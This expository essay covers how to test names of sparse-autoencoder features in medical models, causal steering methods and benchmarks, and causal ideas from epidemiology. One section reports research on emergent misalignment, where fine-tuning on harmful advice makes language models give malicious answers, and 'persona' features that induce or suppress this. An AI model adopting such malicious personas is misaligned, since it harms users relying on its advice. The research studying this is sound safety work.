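Bouchacourt and Brison, of the health technology company Doctolib, had medical experts run such a test. They trained an SAE on a search system that finds passages in the medical literature to answer questions. The system turns each question and passage into a vector, and the SAE turns the vector into a code with 3,072 entries, of which 64 are active. Training used labels for which passages answer which questions, so it was not entirely unsupervised, but it used no labels for medical concepts.

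Five experts received 30 passages and the names of 30 features, and rated on a four-point scale whether the feature in question would be active on each passage. It was active on 15 of them. The average of the five ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the feature was active. The AUROC, the chance that an activating passage gets a higher rating than a non-activating one, was 0.92. The averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages. All three errors were activating passages that the experts had judged not to match the feature's name. The other 12 of the 15 activating passages matched it, a precision of 80 per cent.

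These results are good for the features tested, but the 30 features were a random sample from the 60 with the best automatic scores, about 2 per cent of the dictionary. The sample is also small, so the 95 per cent interval for 27 out of 30 is wide, from about 73 to 98 per cent. Averaging cancels out some individual mistakes, so a single expert would probably do somewhat worse.

Typical features have only automatic scores. Bouchacourt and Brison gave MedGemma each name with up to three activating and three non-activating passages, none of them from the articles used to write the name. MedGemma then estimated the probability that the feature was active. Averaged over features, the correlation was 0.44 and the AUROC 0.74. With two other small language models as judges, the same names got correlations of 0.36 and 0.48. These scores aren't directly comparable with the experts' figures, because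 MedGemma may be a worse judge and the averages are computed differently. But much of the gap may well come from selecting the best 60.

The same names worked less well on five other collections of medical texts, where the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.33. The SAE features were easier to name than the individual entries of the original vectors, which reached a correlation of only 0.21 on the training collection. On that collection, the lists of characteristic words did as well as MedGemma's descriptions, with a correlation of 0.44.

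Most of these tests covered only strong activations, because a feature counted as active only if it was among the 20 strongest for that passage. Another run included all 64. On the training collection, MedGemma gave an average probability of 0.46 when the feature was among the five strongest, 0.13 when it ranked 46th to 64th, and 0.06 when it was inactive. The names are therefore not very informative for weak activations, as with the invented effusion feature outside its top 100 films.

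Some of the examples Bouchacourt and Brison use to explain search results also suggest that names can be too narrow. A feature called "venous thromboembolism prevention" is active on a question about preventing aortic aneurysms and on a passage about preventing Alzheimer's disease. It may respond to prevention in general, and its top passages may just happen to be about blood clots. Another, called "pandemic impact", is active on a question about the impact of kidney stones on quality of life. A reader who relied on these names would expect both features to be inactive on these texts, which is the same kind of mistake the experts made.

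The non-activating passages were probably easy to rule out. The collection spans ten medical disciplines, so a passage that doesn't activate a kidney feature usually isn't about kidneys at all. Passages about other kidney conditions would have been a harder test of the names.

### Machine-written names for medical images

Renzulli and colleagues tested their feature names on chest films using a model, MedGemma, instead of radiologists. Given a feature's name and a longer description, MedGemma decided which films matched from a random sample of 30 that activated the feature and 30 that didn't. Because the sampling was random, weak activations counted too. The highest accuracy was 82 per cent, for the feature named "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema"; guessing would give 50. The SAE produced 21 different names that were at least 70 per cent accurate,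 compared with two from MedCLIP's raw activity.

This comparison favours the SAE because it had more features. About 30 per cent of its 8,192 features were never active, which leaves roughly 5,700, while MedCLIP has only 512. Both figures are about 0.4 per cent of the available features, though the SAE's true share is somewhat higher because the list leaves out duplicate names. Renzulli and colleagues also plotted the accuracies of all the names. Noticeably more names had high accuracy for the SAE than for MedCLIP or for the SAE with its names shuffled, but the three curves had a similar shape overall. The typical SAE feature therefore gained much less than the 21 names suggest.

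Luck may explain some of the 21 names. Someone guessing at random has a 0.13 per cent chance of getting at least 42 of 60 films right, so across 5,700 features this would happen about eight times. Luck can't explain the whole list, because 11 of the names reached at least 73 per cent, which would happen only about once with random guessing. Testing the 21 names again on new films would show which results repeat.

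Testing equal numbers of activating and non-activating films also hides how often a name fits films on which the feature is inactive. On average, each feature is active on about two films in a thousand. Suppose a name fits 73 per cent of the activating films and 27 per cent of the rest. In a thousand films, it would fit one or two on which the feature is active and about 270 on which it isn't, so the feature would be active on fewer than 1 per cent of the films that fit its name. The wording of the names suggests the same problem. Four of the 21 begin with "Right-sided pleural effusion", and two of these differ only in whether the fluid is "with loculations" or "with possible loculations". A radiologist could not tell from the names which of those two features would be active on a given film.

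Wesp and colleagues named features of CT and MRI images from two networks, BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, trained on general ones. They scored each feature by how consistently the ten images that activated it most strongly showed the same few organs, and named only the 100 best-scoring features per network. MedGemma wrote each description from metadata, such as the type of scan and the part of the body, and from five of the feature's 20 strongest images, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. In a separate run, MedGemma ranked five descriptions by how well they fit the same five images. It ranked the feature's own description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance.

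This shows that a description fits the images it was based on better than descriptions of other features do, but not that it fits new images. The four alternatives came from randomly chosen features, so many probably described a different part of the body and were easy to reject.

For more typical features, Wesp and colleagues report only whether the images that activate a feature most strongly show similar organs. Of the 8,192 features in each dictionary, 3,682 for BiomedParse (45 per cent) and 3,577 for DINOv3 (44 per cent) scored higher on this measure than the average of 100 random sets of ten images. The shares would be higher if any features that are never active were excluded, but this is a weak test, because roughly half of all random sets would also score above their own average. The data also contain almost 500 images per scan, and the score does not exclude neighbouring slices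 from one patient. A feature's ten strongest images could therefore show the same organs regardless of what the feature responds to.

Wesp and colleagues say their data exclude pathological cases, so the results concern normal anatomy, not findings such as effusions. No clinician reviewed the names. Wesp and colleagues also did not run the naming test on their network with random weights, although work on language models had found that automatic scores often fail to distinguish such networks from trained ones.

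The most useful test of the names may be a small demonstration of image search. A language model picked the features whose descriptions matched a request for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient, and the system then looked for images that activated those features. The search returned abdominal CT images with DINOv3 but chest images with BiomedParse. A single search proves little, but running many would test the names on images that weren't used to write them.

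### Correct names for the wrong things

A feature can have an accurate name and still be useless to a doctor. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, found several such features by showing learned image attributes to a panel of experts. The study used chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye for eight prediction tasks, including cataract, smoking and low haemoglobin.

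For each task, the researchers trained a classifier and then an image generator that had to preserve the classifier's decisions. They changed the generator's internal attributes one at a time and kept those that most often shifted the classifier's output by more than a set amount. A panel then saw the same image with an attribute turned up and turned down. The panel included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a specialist for each type of image (an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist).

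Two versions of one film should differ mainly in what the attribute controls. This is an advantage over a set of top examples, because twenty films with effusions may also all show drains, show patients lying down and come from the same hospital. The generator may still change two things together if they usually occur together in its training data.

Some of the attributes were well-known signs, such as an enlarged heart and particular types of cataract. The panel also saw plausible differences between the retinas of men and women that Lang and colleagues describe as previously unknown. Other attributes were artefacts. Underexposed chest films made the classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, and eye makeup was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin. A radiologist would immediately understand the name "underexposed film", and it may be accurate, but it describes the image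 rather than the patient.

The extraction relied on labels, because the classifier was trained on them and guided both the generator and the choice of attributes. The attributes are therefore those that mattered most for eight predictions, rather than a sample of everything the generator had learned. The panel also knew what each classifier predicted, and its task was to suggest hypotheses, which Lang and colleagues leave for later studies to test.

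Models trained without labels can rely on artefacts, just as classifiers use any cue that helps them predict a label. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) examined image models for representation learning and anomaly detection in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They found that reliance on irrelevant cues was widespread, and that in medical and industrial applications it led to worse results when the data changed in plausible ways. They trace much of the problem to the models' inductive biases. An unsupervised feature may therefore represent an image's exposure or a hospital's equipment, even though no label rewarded the model for learning it.

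### A protocol for testing names

None of these studies combines a random sample of features, expert judges who don't know the answers, new cases and a comparison with random features. A study with all four could run as follows.

1. Draw 50 features at random from all those that are ever active. If one feature is of special interest, test it as well but report it separately.
2. Take another 50 features from an SAE whose directions stayed at their random starting values, or from one trained on a network with random weights. Name all 100 by the same procedure, and don't change the names afterwards.
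3. Choose new cases from patients who played no part in training or naming, preferably from another hospital. For each feature, take 20 films on which it is active, spread over its whole range, and 20 on which it is inactive. Half of the inactive ones should be near misses, such as films with a drain but no fluid.
4. Have at least two radiologists judge independently whether each film matches the name. They should not know whether the feature is active, whether it comes from the random group, or what the other has answered.
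5. Ask them separately whether each name is a concept they would use and whether it describes the patient or the way the image was made.
6. Report the results for all 50 features, including the median, next to those for the random group. Also report how often the radiologists agreed with each other, since nobody can expect a name to do better than that.

This comes to 4,000 judgements per radiologist, or about 17 hours at 15 seconds each. To save time, the study could test fewer features, as long as they were still drawn at random.

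The 20 inactive films are too few to estimate recall. In the invented archive, only about 2 per cent of inactive films show an effusion, so a random sample of 20 would usually contain none. It is more efficient to collect 100 films on which radiologists have confirmed an effusion and count how many activate the feature. If 60 do, the recall is 60 per cent, give or take about 10 points. Researchers could also check whether other features in the dictionary respond to the 40 films that this one missed.

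## Testing whether changing a feature changes the model as expected

Suppose radiologists have confirmed that feature 9,041 is active when there is fluid around the lung and inactive otherwise. The network may still write its reports without using that feature.

### Predicting a concept and using it

The later layers may get their information about effusions from another direction that rises and falls with this feature on every film. Looking at more films can't reveal this, so someone has to change the feature while leaving the other direction alone.

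Joshi and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of causal claim with a language model that refuses harmful requests. Here are the same three kinds of claim for the effusion feature, with the evidence each one needs.

- **Association.** The feature's value z helps predict whether the report mentions an effusion, so p(report | z) differs from p(report). Running the unedited network on many films is enough to show this.
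- **Effect of an intervention.** Setting the feature to a value α changes how often reports mention an effusion, so p(report | do(z = α)) differs from the rate without the edit. This requires running the network with the edit. The result applies to the films and edits tested, and it doesn't show that the network has no other route to the same output.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular film, the network missed an effusion that it would have reported had the feature been higher. This requires the same film again, with the edit and with everything else held fixed, including the random numbers that pick each word.

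Counterfactuals are easier to study in networks than in patients, because one can run the same film twice, with and without an edit. But this shows only the effect of that particular edit. If the network had not detected the fluid, many other features would probably have been different too, and predicting the report would require a model of how those features depend on each other.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than what the method had established. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may not intend causally.

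### The steering edit

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes a common method, often called clamping, for setting an SAE feature f to a chosen value α. The method has three steps if we leave out the constant offset.

1. Compute the code z and the reconstruction Dz, and keep the error e = x − Dz.
2. Replace the entry z_f with α and leave the other entries alone. Call the new code z′.
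3. Decode the new code and add the error back: x′ = Dz′ + e.

Substituting the error into the last line gives x′ = x + D(z′ − z). The two codes differ only in entry f, so

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f,

where d_f is the feature's column of D. Restoring the error matters because the edit would otherwise also replace x with an imperfect reconstruction, and that alone could change the output.

Because the other features cancel out, the edit adds a multiple of one direction, d_f, to the network's activity. Researchers can test a direction from any other source in the same way, including a random one. Many skip the clamping and add a fixed multiple of d_f at every token.

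For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, and its features have an effusion direction d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and a heart direction d₂ = (1, 0). A film has activity x = (2.5, 1.5) and code z = (2, 1), so the reconstruction is (2.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.3, −0.1). Clamping the effusion feature from 2 to 7 changes the reconstruction to (5.2, 5.6). Adding the error gives x′ = (5.5, 5.5), which equals x + 5d₁.

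Suppose the next layer computes an effusion score w·x. The edit changes this score by (α − z_f)(w·d_f). If w = (0, 1), the score rises from 1.5 to 5.5. If w = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d₁, the score stays at 1.1 for any α. The formula has no term for how well the feature predicts effusions. Real layers are not linear, so the formula holds only approximately and for small edits, with w as the gradient of the output.

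The best direction for reading a concept may also be a poor one for changing it. Suppose the first number in a layer is fluid plus exposure and the second is exposure alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers fluid perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first. But adding (1, −1) to the layer's activity raises fluid by 2 and lowers exposure by 1. Raising fluid by 1 without changing exposure requires adding (1, 0). For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen use the decoder column as the feature's direction rather than the encoder weights that detect it.

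### Ablation, dose and side effects

Ablation removes a feature by setting α to 0, which in the example leaves x′ = (1.3, −0.1). Activity along the effusion direction falls from 2.7 to 0.7 rather than to 0, because the heart direction points partly the same way and the error contributes a little. Ablating a feature therefore may not remove all the information the network has about the concept.

Raising a feature tests whether it is enough to produce an output, and ablating it tests whether the output depends on it. Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both. Ablation has no effect where the feature is already zero, so it is informative only on films where the feature is active and the unedited report mentions an effusion. If the report still mentions the effusion after ablation, another feature may be supplying the same information. Subtracting a fixed multiple of d_f is a different test,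 since it also changes the network's activations on films where the feature was inactive and can push the feature's activity to values that never occur naturally.

The size of the edit, or dose, also matters. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that larger edits made a language model follow its instructions less well with every steering method tested. In earlier layers, raising the dose made the intended concept more prominent at first, then less so. Studies should therefore report results at several doses and give each dose relative to the length of the activity vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example from the language model Qwen, whose activity had an average length of 1,577 on the prompt but only about 840 on the text it generated. An edit of length 1,000 would lengthen the prompt activity by about 18 per cent, but the measured increase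 was 57 per cent because it included the generated text.

Steering can have obvious side effects. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a "China" feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. With an "alcohol" feature, it correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about drinking. Steering an effusion feature in a chest X-ray model should change the report's findings on effusions but not those on the ribs. Counting changes to unrelated findings would test this.

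### Random directions of equal size

A large enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output, so researchers need to compare a feature's effect with those of random directions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, scaled to the length of the steering vector and kept the same for every prompt, and subtracts the effect of each from the steering vector's effect. After this adjustment, the average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answers but zero with reversed ones, a difference that a test using only one answer format would have missed.

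Comparing a steering vector with only five random vectors is a weak test, because a steering vector no better than random would still beat all five in one case out of six. With 50 random vectors, the chance falls to one in 51, or about 2 per cent. *Steering grids* used five random directions across a range of doses and 50 at the dose that mattered most.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control, because in a large network most of them are almost perpendicular to anything the later layers respond to. Other features from the same dictionary are a stricter control, because they lie along directions in which the activity varies, and steering with them shows whether the effect is specific to the chosen feature. Even partly random dictionaries did well in the causal-editing tests described earlier, so a successful edit alone is weak evidence that training found the right direction.

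### How SAEs ranked on AxBench

AxBench tests whether a method can detect a named concept in text and make a language model write about it. Wu and colleagues used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published names that a language model had written for SAE features.

The methods that need labels were trained on 144 generated examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test used new examples, some of which contained a related word in a different sense. To test steering, the model generated responses to ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

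A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any measure gets 0.

The table gives averages over the four layers. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
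|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activity with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the feature that already has the name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
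| SAE with labels | Uses the feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns to classify the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An answer with no zeros on the three measures scores at least 1 overall, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83 per cent of its steered answers scored zero on at least one measure. Difference in means, which needs only labelled examples and a subtraction, did somewhat better.

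A method can be good at detection but poor at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but had the lowest steering score in the table. Choosing SAE features with labels improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

A low SAE score can mean that the direction has little effect or that its name is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published names tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas, which partly explains the result. The comparison with prompting mainly tests usefulness. These models learned to follow instructions, so a feature could be a real part of how they work and still be a worse way to control them than prompting.

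Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer one explanation for the poor steering. They gave each feature an input score, for how well the words it favours match the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well those words match what the model writes when the feature is steered. Features with high output scores worked much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best for steering it.

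### A rebuttal that used annotated data

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They used existing SAEs for Gemma-2-9B without retraining them, but selected and named the features differently. Their data came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

They measured the share of words in each post on which a feature was active, then checked how well a high share predicted each tag. The match score combined precision and recall and adjusted for how common the tag was. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They steered with each feature at 20 doses on 20 instructions. They used some of the answers to choose the dose and the others to score it.

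Steering with features from several forums came close to the LoRA score of about 0.6 that Wu and colleagues had reported for this model, but prompting still scored higher. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the concept score alone, so the features did bring up the topics they were named after. The remaining gap was in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled way of damaging the model and see its main use in research.

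Several comparisons suggest that the gain came from how the features were selected and named. With 100 random features and their published names, scores were about as low as on AxBench, so the new test procedure can't explain the gain. Features the method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their published names. Making the SAE sparser had little effect, and leaving out the output-score filter reduced performance only modestly. The directions came from training without labels, but finding the useful ones and naming them correctly required annotated text.

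This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features with labels did not help, but the two procedures differ. Wu and colleagues fixed the concept and looked for the best feature, even if the dictionary had no good one. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations and kept only the best matches. The latter result shows that some features control the model as their names predict, but not that a user could find such a feature for a concept chosen in advance.

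The comparison with LoRA is also loose. The reference score comes from other concepts and other layers, and the forum tags are simpler than the published feature names. Prompting scores rose with the new names too, which suggests the task had become easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one dose for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the dose separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer another model, Llama-3.1-8B, well with the SAEs they tried.

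The judge makes mistakes in both studies. In one example from the rebuttal, a "Spain" feature made the model write a comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it no points for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen had a small group of students rate some answers. The students were generally more generous than the language-model judge, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method.

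### Persona features that control misbehaviour

The most convincing successes concern emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for features behind this in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's activity before it had learned to act as an assistant.

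They then compared how active the SAE's features were before and after the harmful fine-tuning, using 44 prompts likely to bring out the misbehaviour, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each, took the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and tested those at 15 doses. For each feature, they used the highest dose that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. This limit matters because a model that produces garbled text may also produce something a judge counts as harmful.

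Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

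Wang and colleagues point out that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a language model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief. Although nobody labelled the features during training, the search relied heavily on a test for the behaviour.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and added a control with random features. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field, so that features that rise with any training in that field would cancel out. Each model answered each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. Between 17 and 35 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on harmful advice, and almost none were after training on good advice.

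The researchers started with the 200 features per field whose activity had risen or fallen most and picked 25 to 39 per model, mainly by reading the features' descriptions. Of these 126 features, 25 induced misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The table shows the best feature in each model, again with at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

| Model | Best feature | Misaligned answers with steering | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
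|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features per model, drawn at random from the same pools of strongly shifted features. This control is stricter than using arbitrary directions, because fine-tuning had changed these features too. At their best doses, the random features produced on average 0.06 per cent misaligned answers in Gemma 2, 0.06 per cent in Llama and 0.20 per cent in Qwen. The selected features averaged 4.63, 2.22 and 3.28 per cent. The overall difference was 3.27 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.97 to 4.70.

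Steering with just any shifted feature therefore doesn't produce coherent misalignment. The descriptions helped pick out features that do, but not reliably, since four out of five selected features failed. The size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect under steering. The control is imperfect because the reported averages leave out Gemma 3, which had the most striking result, and because the researchers tried extra steering strengths for promising features, which gives the selected group a small advantage.

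Suppressing misalignment also worked, though often with different features. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers to about 1 per cent in all three fields. But the features that induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to suppress it across all fields. So a feature can be enough to cause a behaviour in one model without being the cause of that behaviour in a fine-tuned copy.

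Adding features that the harmful training had weakened also reduced misaligned answers. In Llama, a feature for statements about being an assistant reduced them from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent after medical fine-tuning. In Gemma 2, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced them from 27.5 to 1.3 per cent. It seems unlikely that a lack of politeness had caused the harmful advice. Pushing a model towards a different style may suppress a behaviour without changing its cause, so suppressing it is weak evidence about the mechanism. Setting the persona feature to zero wherever it is active in the misaligned model would test more directly whether the misbehaviour depends on it.

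## Judging whether a feature can be changed in the world

Steering can remove an effusion from the report without changing the patient, so testing whether a feature can be manipulated in the world requires intervening on patients. Before intervening, researchers have to decide what would count as changing the fluid and nothing else.

### Woodward's account of intervention

The philosopher James Woodward developed the idea that a cause is something one could use to change its effect, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X with respect to Y has to meet four conditions:

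1. It changes X.
2. While it lasts, X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. If it affects Y at all, it does so only by changing X.
4. It is unrelated to anything else that affects Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change "surgical" and gives examples of changes that fall short. A barometer's needle drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If an experimenter moves the needle by hand but sets it low whenever the pressure is low, the change breaks the fourth condition, and a low needle still predicts storms even though moving it causes none. Giving patients a useless drug breaks the third condition if they recover faster because being treated has a placebo effect.

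Steering the effusion feature changes the model's activations but leaves the fluid in the patient's chest. Draining the fluid is a better test of whether the feature can be changed in the world, though it doesn't automatically count as an intervention in Woodward's sense.

The drain shows up on the next film and may raise the feature, so the third condition fails unless someone removes the drain first. Doctors also tend to drain the sickest patients and may give them diuretics or antibiotics at the same time, so the fourth condition can fail too. Comparing each patient's films before and after draining accounts for differences between patients but not for the other treatments.

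Woodward's conditions don't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. So a feature could represent a real cause of illness that nobody can change.

### Total cholesterol and ambiguous manipulations

A change that affects only the intended variable can still be ambiguous if that variable combines several things. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), use an invented example in which researchers find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease in the example, and HDL, which prevents it. Any change to the total must change LDL, HDL or both.

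The table shows the example's figures. The population shares follow from assuming that 20 per cent of people have high HDL, that 40 per cent have high LDL, and that the two are independent.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

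Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium gives a heart disease risk of 80 per cent if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 10 per cent if HDL is high and LDL is low. Among people who already have a medium total, 61 per cent have heart disease, which is the wrong prediction in both cases. A randomised trial would measure only the effect of the drug or diet the researchers used. Its data wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on heart disease.

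The same thing happens on a continuous scale. Suppose risk rises by 2 for every unit of LDL and falls by 1 for every unit of HDL. Adding 10 to total cholesterol then changes the risk by +20 if the increase is all LDL and by −10 if it is all HDL. Trials of drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so HDL may not protect the heart at all. If it has no effect, adding 10 to the total still changes the risk by anything from 0 to 20, depending on how much of the increase is LDL.

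Learned features can easily be sums of this kind. The rotated feature u₁ from the earlier example is the sum of fluid and heart size, divided by √2. Raising it by one unit could mean adding 1.41 units of fluid, enlarging the heart by 1.41 units, or some of both. A doctor who was told that u₁ predicts death would not know whether to treat the fluid or the heart size.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines make the risk of heart disease depend only on total cholesterol, at 10, 30 and 80 per cent for low, medium and high totals. How someone reaches a medium total then doesn't affect that risk. But another disease in the example affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of people with low HDL, so the effect of setting the total to medium on that disease is still ambiguous. Whether a feature is safe to treat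 as a single cause therefore has to be judged for a particular outcome.

Even researchers who have never heard of HDL could use this other disease as a sign that the total may combine several causes. In the first version of the example, among people with a medium total, 36 per cent of those with the other disease have heart disease, compared with 77 per cent of those without it. In the second version, the figure is 30 per cent in both groups. Similarly, if patients with the same value of a learned feature have different outcomes depending on some other measurement, the feature may combine several causes. This isn't proof, because the other measurement could be related to the outcome for a different reason.

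### The dispute over body mass index

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem in the case of body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that observational studies can't establish how many deaths obesity causes, because they don't specify how people's BMI would change. Exercise, liposuction and a wasting illness can all lower a person's BMI to 20, but they have very different effects on how long the person lives.

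Their technical objection is about consistency, which most methods for estimating causal effects assume. Consistency requires that if a person's BMI was 20, the outcome they had is the outcome they would have had with a BMI of 20. But if the outcome depends on how the person reached that BMI, "the outcome with a BMI of 20" has no single meaning. In their view, it is meaningless to attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity without naming an intervention.

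*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which argues for a pluralistic approach, objects that this would rule out too much. Epidemiologists have successfully studied high blood pressure, high cholesterol and the cancer-related gene variants BRCA1 and BRCA2 as causes, though these are also states rather than actions. Critics replied that interventions only had to be well defined, even if humans couldn't carry them out. In their *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and other critics, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) said that nobody had made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

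Judea Pearl rejected the argument on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), and again in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He distinguishes the effect of obesity from the side effects of the methods for changing it. On the blog, he compares denying that obesity has effects because every treatment has side effects to saying that stars do not move because telescopes have imperfections.

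Pearl's reply works well when the trouble is a side effect, but less well when the variable itself is a mixture. Exercise strengthens the heart whether or not a person loses weight, and with enough data one can try to separate that effect from the effect of weight loss. BMI, however, mixes fat and muscle. For someone 1.75 metres tall, losing 10 kilograms of either lowers BMI by 3.3, so losing fat and losing muscle are two ways of lowering BMI, not side effects of lowering it. Both side effects and mixtures can cause the vagueness that Hernán and Taubman complain of, but only a finer variable, such as body fat, deals with a mixture.

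A loosely defined cause can still be useful, and researchers can test how useful by changing it in several different ways. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to do this for weight loss. They note that researchers can't randomly assign people to lose weight, but could assign them to several treatments that might cause weight loss through different mechanisms. If all the treatments improve health to a similar degree, the weight loss itself is probably responsible. Blood pressure has largely passed a test like this, since drugs that lower it in quite different ways reduce strokes.

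Researchers could apply the same test to the effusion feature by draining the fluid with a needle, giving diuretics and treating an underlying infection. If the feature falls by about the same amount per 100 millilitres of fluid removed, whichever treatment is used, "fluid" describes what it tracks well enough. If it falls much more with diuretics, it may also respond to heart size, which diuretics can reduce.

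### Observational and causal classes of images

Perhaps one could avoid the problem by defining features through their effects from the start. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt proposed a way to do this in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2015). They choose a target T, such as a person's response to an image, and sort all possible images into classes in two ways:

- Two images are in the same observational class if p(T | image) is the same for both.
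- Two images are in the same causal class if p(T | do(image)) is the same for both, where do(image) means that someone shows the image regardless of the circumstances that would normally produce it.

Suppose T is whether a doctor orders a CT scan after seeing a chest film. The doctor responds to whiteness at the base of the lung. Half the patients are in intensive care, where doctors order more scans whatever the film shows. Only the films taken there, and all of them, carry a "portable" stamp. Whiteness is equally common in patients inside and outside intensive care. The probabilities might be as follows.

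| Film | Ordinary practice, p(scan \| film) | Film swapped at random, p(scan \| do(film)) |
|---|---|---|
| White base, stamp | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| White base, no stamp | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Clear base, stamp | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clear base, no stamp | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The films fall into four observational classes but only two causal ones. The stamp helps predict scans because it shows where the patient is, but adding it to a film would not make the doctor order a scan. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, for almost all probability distributions, the causal classes come from merging observational ones. An experimenter can therefore find the observational classes first and then test one film from each, which takes four experiments here instead of one for every possible film.

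The difference is even greater if T is the fluid in the patient's chest. In ordinary practice, the probability of fluid varies widely between films. But replacing a patient's film with another has no effect on the fluid, so every film belongs to the same causal class. If T is instead the output of a network that sees only the film, the two sets of classes are identical, because nothing else influences both the film and the output. The distinction is therefore most useful for targets, such as a doctor's decisions, that respond to images but also depend on other things.

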